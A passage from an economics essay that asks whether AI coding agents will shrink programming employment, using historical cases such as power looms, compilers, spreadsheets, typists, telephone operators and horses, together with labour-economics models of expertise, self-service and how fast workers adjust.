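The slow growth in releases also matters for jobs, because the number of jobs depends on how much finished software each developer produces. The table applies the employment rule from the first section, with constant wages and elasticity, to the gain in releases and to the gain in commits.

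| Gain in output per developer | Employment if elasticity is 0.5 | Employment if elasticity is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent (releases) | −12% | +14% |
| 180 per cent (commits) | −40% | +67% |

If AI has raised finished output per developer by only 30 per cent, then even with inelastic demand, about one in eight developers would lose their jobs. If agents become as good at review and release work as they are at writing code, the effect could be several times larger, whether jobs are lost or gained.

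### Pay

Pay has changed much less than employment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median software developer earned $133,080 in May 2024 and the median programmer $98,670, compared with $49,500 for all occupations. In the ADP data, base salaries followed similar trends in occupations more and less exposed to AI, for both younger and older workers.

Salaries for software developers aged 22 to 25 rose slightly faster than those of older developers after ChatGPT's release, though the difference later shrank. Individual developers may not have received better offers, because the average pay of young developers also rises when companies stop hiring the lowest-paid beginners.

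Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this by studying people who stayed with the same employer separately from new recruits. Among those who stayed, pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, whatever their age. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to exposure. Both differences were small compared with the gap in employment.

The prediction that programmers will earn less has not come true yet, but the payroll figures leave out bonuses and company shares. These can be a large part of a developer's income, and companies could have cut them without changing salaries. Employers also rarely reduce base pay, so a weaker market may take several years to affect it.

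### Programs made by amateurs

People with no training can now ask an agent for a working program. The surge in new apps is consistent with many of them doing so, but app stores don't record whether a professional made an app. Demirer and colleagues found larger gains among less active developers, although everyone in their study already used GitHub, so few can have been complete beginners.

Some amateurs stop at a prototype. Narayanan and Kapoor repeat a warning that chief executives are especially likely to overestimate AI, because they can quickly build a demonstration but don't see the 90 per cent of the work needed to turn it into a product. If a hairdresser asks an agent for a booking page, the page may work until two customers pay for the last appointment at the same moment. An agent can prevent this, and a good one might do so without being asked, but a professional would know to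 check for it before a customer complained.

For a small salon this may not matter. The hairdresser would probably never have hired a programmer, and apologizing occasionally is easier than paying for professional software. As with spreadsheets, much of what amateurs make is probably software that no professional would have been hired to write. But professionals do lose work when a company uses an employee's homemade program instead of paying for one, or cancels a subscription because its own staff can build something good enough.

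The formula for typists can also show how much software amateurs could make before professional programming employment shrinks. If demand for software doubles and each developer produces 30 per cent more, the threshold is 35 per cent of all software. As with typing, employment statistics do not measure amateurs' actual share.

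## What the cases share and where AI differs

Power looms, compilers and word processors all let one person do the work of several, but they had very different effects on the people who used to do that work. The periods in the table vary because the surviving records cover different years.

| Tool and task automated | Who ran the tool | Demand for the product | Jobs after about twenty years | Incumbents | Where the work went |
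|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power loom, Britain: weaving cotton | Factory workers, mostly women and children | Grew fast | Handweavers −44%, all cotton workers +8% (1820–1839) | Many stayed and became very poor | Factories |
| Better looms, American mills: tending cloth | Mill weavers | Grew for over a century, then stalled | Rose in the 19th century, fell about 95% from 1958 to 2011 | Learned to mind more looms for little extra pay | Stayed in the mills |
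| Power loom, Fukui: weaving silk | Factory weavers, mostly young women | Not measured | Women's jobs −20 to −30% (within ten years) | Not traced | Factories with power looms |
| FORTRAN and COBOL: writing machine instructions | Mostly programmers | Grew very fast | Computer specialists from 12,000 (an undercount) to 584,000 (1960–1980) | Mostly not traced | Compilers |
| 4GLs: writing reports and queries | Programmers and office staff | Grew fast | Programmers roughly doubled (1980–1999) | Not traced | Partly to office staff |
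| Spreadsheet: recalculating figures | Accountants and managers | Grew fast | Bookkeeping clerks −15% (1985–2000), probably for other reasons | Not traced | Accountants, managers and analysts |
| Visual Basic: building windows and buttons | Programmers and amateurs | Grew fast | Computing jobs doubled (1990–2000) | Some COBOL programmers switched to it | Makers of controls, and amateurs |
| Word processor: retyping | Typists, then almost everyone | Grew | Typists about −70% (1980–2000) | Not traced | Managers and other office staff |
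| Computer typesetting: setting type | Reporters, editors and designers | Grew somewhat | Staff of specialist firms −64% (from 1987) | New York printers kept their jobs by contract | Writers and designers |
| Dial telephone: connecting calls | Callers | Grew fast | Operators +13% nationally (1920–1940), but young operators −50 to −80% where cities switched | Older women did worst | Callers |

### Demand grew even where jobs disappeared

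Demand for the product grew in nearly every case, even where the occupation collapsed. The elasticity of demand helps explain why American cotton mills added workers for a century and later lost them. It can't explain why programmers did so much better than typists, because offices wanted more of both software and text.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast programming with farming, where mechanisation eliminated most jobs. They argue that people can eat only so much, whereas the amount of software in the world has grown a millionfold. This explains the difference between farmers and programmers well, but the case of typists shows that growing demand is not enough to protect jobs.

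### Whether customers could use the tool themselves

Who ran the tool mattered more. Programmers ran the compilers, so they did the extra work that cheaper software created. Typists, typesetters and telephone operators lost their work to the people they had served, and handloom weavers lost theirs to other workers. Office staff ran their own spreadsheets, but this did programmers little harm because few companies had paid programmers to do those calculations.

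*How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) found a similar pattern across American occupations from 1980 to 2013. At the average level of computer use, an occupation's own computer use was associated with about 1.7 per cent more employment growth a year. But occupations grew more slowly if other workers in the same industry used computers more. Graphic designers with computers, for example, took over work from typesetters. The second effect offset most of the first, leaving a net gain of 0.45 per cent a year. These are correlations, and growing occupations may have bought more computers because they were growing.

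Self-service does not always destroy jobs. Cash machines let customers do one of the teller's tasks themselves, yet Bessen reports that American banks employed more tellers after the machines became common, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The number of tellers has fallen since he wrote, as customers have moved to banking on their phones and often no longer need to visit a branch.

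### Whether the tool removed the expert work

A tool can take over the hardest part of a job or the easiest. Autor and Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that this determines whether the remaining workers earn more or less.

In their model, expert tasks range in difficulty from 0 to 1, and workers' expertise is spread evenly over the same range. A worker with expertise e can do any task of difficulty e or below. An occupation combines expert tasks up to difficulty φ with generic tasks that anyone can do and no machine can. Machines can do expert tasks up to difficulty I, which rises as technology improves. Each worker must be able to do everything that machines can't, so only people with expertise of at least φ can enter.

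While machines take over only the easier expert tasks, experts produce more and earn more. Once machines have taken over all the expert tasks, only generic tasks remain and anyone can enter the occupation. Pay then falls to the level of other unskilled work.

This can happen suddenly. An occupation with φ units of expert tasks has θ(1 − φ) units of generic ones, where θ is a constant above 1. If φ is 0.6 and θ is 2, the occupation has 0.8 units of generic tasks.

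| Hardest task machines can do (I) | Share of tasks automated | Share of workers who qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 43% | 100% |

The last step automates only another 7 per cent of the tasks but opens the job to everyone, even though people still do more than half the work.

Autor and Thompson tested the model by comparing official descriptions of 303 American occupations in 1977 and 2018. They used a language model to match tasks with similar meanings and identify which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. They measured expertise by vocabulary, counting a word as expert if it is rare and used mostly in one field, so "luminance" scores as far more expert than "color". The measure is crude, and it underrates managers because official descriptions of their duties are vague, but it predicts pay well even after allowing for education.

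These are their estimates of how changes in an occupation's tasks affected pay and employment between 1980 and 2018. Each estimate holds the other change constant.

| Change over a decade | Hourly pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

Employment in an occupation falls as the expertise it requires rises, because fewer people qualify. But automation also changes the number of tasks. Suppose a tool removes a tenth of an occupation's tasks and lowers its average expertise by 0.1 standard deviations. By these estimates, easier entry would raise employment by about 5 per cent, but the loss of tasks would cut it by 14 per cent. The occupation would end up with about 9 per cent fewer jobs and 5 per cent lower pay.

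Autor and Thompson's main example compares two kinds of clerk. Computers took over much of accounting clerks' routine recording and left them with more of the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their average pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour after inflation, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost harder tasks, such as calculating prices, and kept simpler ones, such as counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

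Other explanations are possible. The growth of warehouses must have created some of the inventory jobs, and Autor and Thompson accept that employers may have needed fewer accounting clerks because they already had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

The theory is least useful for occupations that nearly disappeared, because it assumes that demand is elastic and that every occupation keeps some tasks only people can do. Telephone operators were one of four occupations whose employment fell far more than the model could explain. One test had to exclude typists because all of their tasks were routine, which left nothing to compare.

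It is unclear whether AI removes the expert part of programming or the simpler part. If writing code is the expert part, more people should enter the trade and pay should fall. If the expert part is deciding what to build and judging the result, the trade should become smaller and better paid. Autor and Thompson (2026) write in *Beyond Job Displacement* that removing simpler tasks "winnows out less expert workers". So far, junior hiring has fallen and pay has changed little, which fits the second possibility better. But in Autor and Thompson's model, pay can rise for years as machines take over easier tasks, then fall once machines can do the hardest one, so programmers' current salaries are a poor guide to later ones.

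### The optimists' case

In each wave O'Reilly describes, from compilers to cloud computing, successful programmers replaced an old skill with a new one. Computer makers once needed engineers to write drivers, the low-level programs that control devices such as printers. Windows came with drivers, so most programmers could ignore them and write applications for its hundreds of millions of users.

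O'Reilly accepts that each breakthrough lets ordinary people do work that used to require a specialist, but he argues that it also makes possible more ambitious products that need specialists. WordPress let amateurs build websites, for example, while the most successful sites became so complex that programmers began to specialise in different parts of them. Customers also come to expect more. A single frame of a recent Marvel film may take as long to render as the whole first Pixar film did, because studios have used faster computers to make better pictures.

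He also cites the programmer Steve Yegge, who expects AI to replace developers who refuse to use the new tools rather than junior developers. The hiring evidence in the previous section suggests that junior developers have suffered more so far.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that programmers might still be needed even if AI writes all the code, because coding is only part of their job. They cite a review in which the share of time developers spent coding ranged from 9 to 61 per cent across studies. If coding became instantaneous and nothing else changed, output per developer would rise by 10 per cent at the lower figure and by 156 per cent at the higher one. Their claim that perfect coding would change little therefore depends heavily on which figure is right.

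Narayanan and Kapoor expect the rest of the work to remain human for different reasons. When AI can make a certain kind of decision well, every company can buy that decision and none gains an advantage from it. Companies then compete on harder decisions, which people still make. People also have to answer for what they deliver. They argue that even if AI became reliable enough to work alone, society could use laws and professional norms to keep people in charge. They compare the future software engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

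This is a good argument that some engineers will remain, but we can't infer from it how many. A crane needs an operator, but that one operator can replace a large gang of labourers. Similarly, a company with fifty developers may not have enough difficult decisions to keep them all busy.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that amateurs will take over. They write that people hoped FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL would open programming to everyone, but "It never happened." Spreadsheets are an important exception. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the difference may become one of terminology if, for example, lawyers who direct agents end up making legal software.

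### How AI could break the pattern

Earlier programming tools, from FORTRAN to Visual Basic, translated what a person had already worked out. As these tools made coding easier, programmers could spend more time deciding what a program should do.

A coding agent can help with those decisions too. Suppose a vet asks for a program that reminds owners about vaccinations. A compiler can't do anything with that request, but an agent can ask how to handle animals that have died, propose a schedule for each vaccine, and write rules for the vet to approve. The vet still makes the decisions but may no longer need an analyst to work out what needs deciding. In Hopper's terms, the agent does the coder's job, much of the programmer's and some of the analyst's.

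Agents also test the code they write. *The Semi-Executable Stack* (Feldt, Lenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists routine tests, simple bug fixes and small integration jobs among the tasks that now look more exposed to AI. Some of these tasks are part of the delivery work that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep.

Testing doesn't catch every mistake. If the agent wrongly assumes that a vaccine lasts one year instead of three, it may write a test for yearly reminders, and the program will pass. Someone who knows about vaccines has to notice the error, but that person could be the vet rather than a programmer.

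AI could also weaken the creation of new kinds of jobs, which has replaced lost jobs in the past. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller, 2021) estimates that most Americans work in kinds of jobs that have appeared since 1940. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) finds that young and highly educated workers do a disproportionate share of new work. If AI learned new tasks as soon as they appeared, it could hurt the same young workers who already find it harder to get a first programming job.

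AI agents can both write and maintain programs, so they could also take over the maintenance work that grew up after compilers. O'Reilly's example of a new occupation is the "agent engineer", who builds AI agents that deal with a company's customers. The AI company Sierra assigns a team of engineers to each client company for this work, but O'Reilly accepts that AI may eventually do it alone. New tasks will support programmers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than AI for long enough to make a career of them.

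### Workers and horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief asked whether "humans could go the way of horses" (Edwards 2026, *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*). Tractors and cars eventually took over nearly all the work horses did, and some people fear that AI will do the same to humans.

Demand for horses had survived many earlier inventions. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that a horse could pull about 50 times as much along a canal as on a road, yet Britain did not end up with fewer horses. When the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 to one within three years. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from stations, and the number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

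*You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) reports that the number of horses in the United States grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms. The first petrol tractors were too big and clumsy to work between rows of growing crops, but a model introduced in 1924 could, and later models improved on it. Someone in 1900 who had studied all the failed predictions would have had good reason to expect horses to remain in use.

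Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning that they give up less other work to do it than a machine would. The LessWrong essay shows why this did not keep horses in work. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10. A farmer who has both should let the horse plough an acre, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if hauling earns 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds only $1 a day. If it costs $1.20 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it.

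The farmer could also buy another tractor. *What about the horses*, another LessWrong page, includes the objection that economists usually assume a fixed number of workers, but companies can keep adding AI systems. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* cites a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages move towards the cost of the computing power needed to copy a worker's skills. If that cost became very low, people might still have work but earn little.

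Tabarrok (2025) argues in *What About The Horses?* that human labour would keep its value even if AI matched people's general abilities. Unlike horses, people can learn to use new machines, own them, and spend the profits on services from other people.

Albrecht argues that human work would disappear completely only if nobody bought anything that involved human labour at any stage. Suppose AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy, and people spend the other 15 per cent on things such as elder care and live performances, in which at least 30 per cent of the cost is human labour. Workers would then receive at least

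0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

or 4.5 per cent of all spending. Albrecht presents this as a minimum, not a forecast, and notes that total pay could still rise if the economy grew enough. But if workers now receive 60 per cent, the economy would have to grow about thirteenfold just to keep their total pay the same.

Albrecht also discusses an objection from the economist Philip Trammell, who thinks AI could keep inventing products that draw spending away from human services. Albrecht answers that people have bought more services as they have become richer, and that buyers in experiments would pay a larger premium for exclusive art if a person had made it.

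None of this protects programmers much. Few people who use a payroll program care whether a person wrote it, and in Albrecht's example, software is among the 85 per cent that AI takes over. Human work in general could survive even if programming ended.

### How much the failed predictions prove

A sceptic might list five tools that did not end programming: compilers, fourth-generation languages, CASE tools, Visual Basic and low-code tools. But even if each tool had a 45 per cent chance of ending programming, all five would fail to do so about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ = 0.05). Five failures are therefore too few to show that the next tool is very unlikely to end programming.

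The evidence is even weaker than this calculation suggests, because it treats the five tools as separate experiments. Their periods overlapped, and throughout them programmers benefited from cheaper computers and the spread of computers into new industries. That growth might have protected programmers' jobs from all five tools, whatever effect the tools had on demand. People also choose the tools on such lists knowing that programming survived. A similar list for typists, which might include the electric typewriter and the dictating machine, would have looked just as reassuring in 1975.

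The failures refute the common argument that a tool which makes code much easier to write must reduce the number of programmers, since compilers made code much easier to write without doing so. The similarities between the cases help show what to look for, such as whether customers can do the work themselves, but they are less useful for calculating the odds that programming will end.

Bessen's count begins with all 271 occupations in the 1950 census, which avoids the problem of choosing cases after the outcomes are known. In that count, automation largely eliminated only the elevator operator. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that another 32 occupations disappeared because demand fell and five because technology made them obsolete. Bessen's 2016 paper also examines 37 occupations that other researchers had judged fully automatable in 2013,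 including accountants and loan officers. None had been completely automated three years later, though that was very little time.

Bessen's count is good evidence that machines rarely take over every task in an occupation, but it was not designed to measure how many workers lose their jobs. He also distinguishes automation from self-service, such as airline check-in kiosks, which he says move work from the ticket agent to the passenger. By that definition, even the complete disappearance of typists might not have counted if managers had taken over their typing. The count therefore largely misses the kind of change that most harmed typists and typesetters.

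### How speed affects incumbents

A trade can shrink without layoffs if it shrinks no faster than its members retire or leave. If 3 per cent of them do so each year and employers replace none, the trade will be 14 per cent smaller after five years and 46 per cent smaller after twenty. If a tool removes nearly half the jobs in five years, about a third of the original workers will have to leave before they otherwise would have.

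Typists' jobs mostly disappeared gradually. The dial telephone spread even more slowly, but an operator could lose her job overnight when her city switched. For people already in a job, how quickly their employer adopts a tool can matter more than how quickly the country does.

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, models an economy in which displaced workers must retrain but only a limited number can do so at once. Some of those who have to wait give up and never work again. If two economies eventually automate the same number of jobs, the one that does so faster permanently loses more workers.

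As an invented example, suppose AI displaces 100,000 people, 5,000 can retrain each year, and a tenth of those still waiting at the end of each year give up for good. If the job losses are spread evenly over twenty years, everyone retrains without waiting. If they all happen within five years, about 37,000 people give up. Either doubling the training places or slowing adoption would reduce that number.

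Older workers are likely to do worst. In *Too Old to Adjust* (2026), Levy Yeyati assumes that they are less likely to finish retraining and more likely to give up, which fits what happened to older telephone operators. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar argue that when a new technology needs skills very different from those used in the rest of the economy, the workforce adjusts mainly as young people enter, because older workers find it hard to switch. Programmers may find switching easier, since directing an AI agent uses much of what they already know.

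People have taken up AI unusually quickly. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that workers adopted it faster than the personal computer, when each is measured from its first mass-market product. By late 2024, 27 per cent of employed Americans had used it for work in the previous week. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62 per cent of Americans used it at work or at home in May 2026, but only a quarter of them used it every day.

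Most programmers who adopted agents still have their jobs. So far employers seem to have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer beginners, which protects current programmers only while the work disappears no faster than people leave. If agents became able to do most of the remaining work within a few years, a hiring freeze would not be enough to avoid layoffs, and experienced programmers would have much less time to adapt than typists did.
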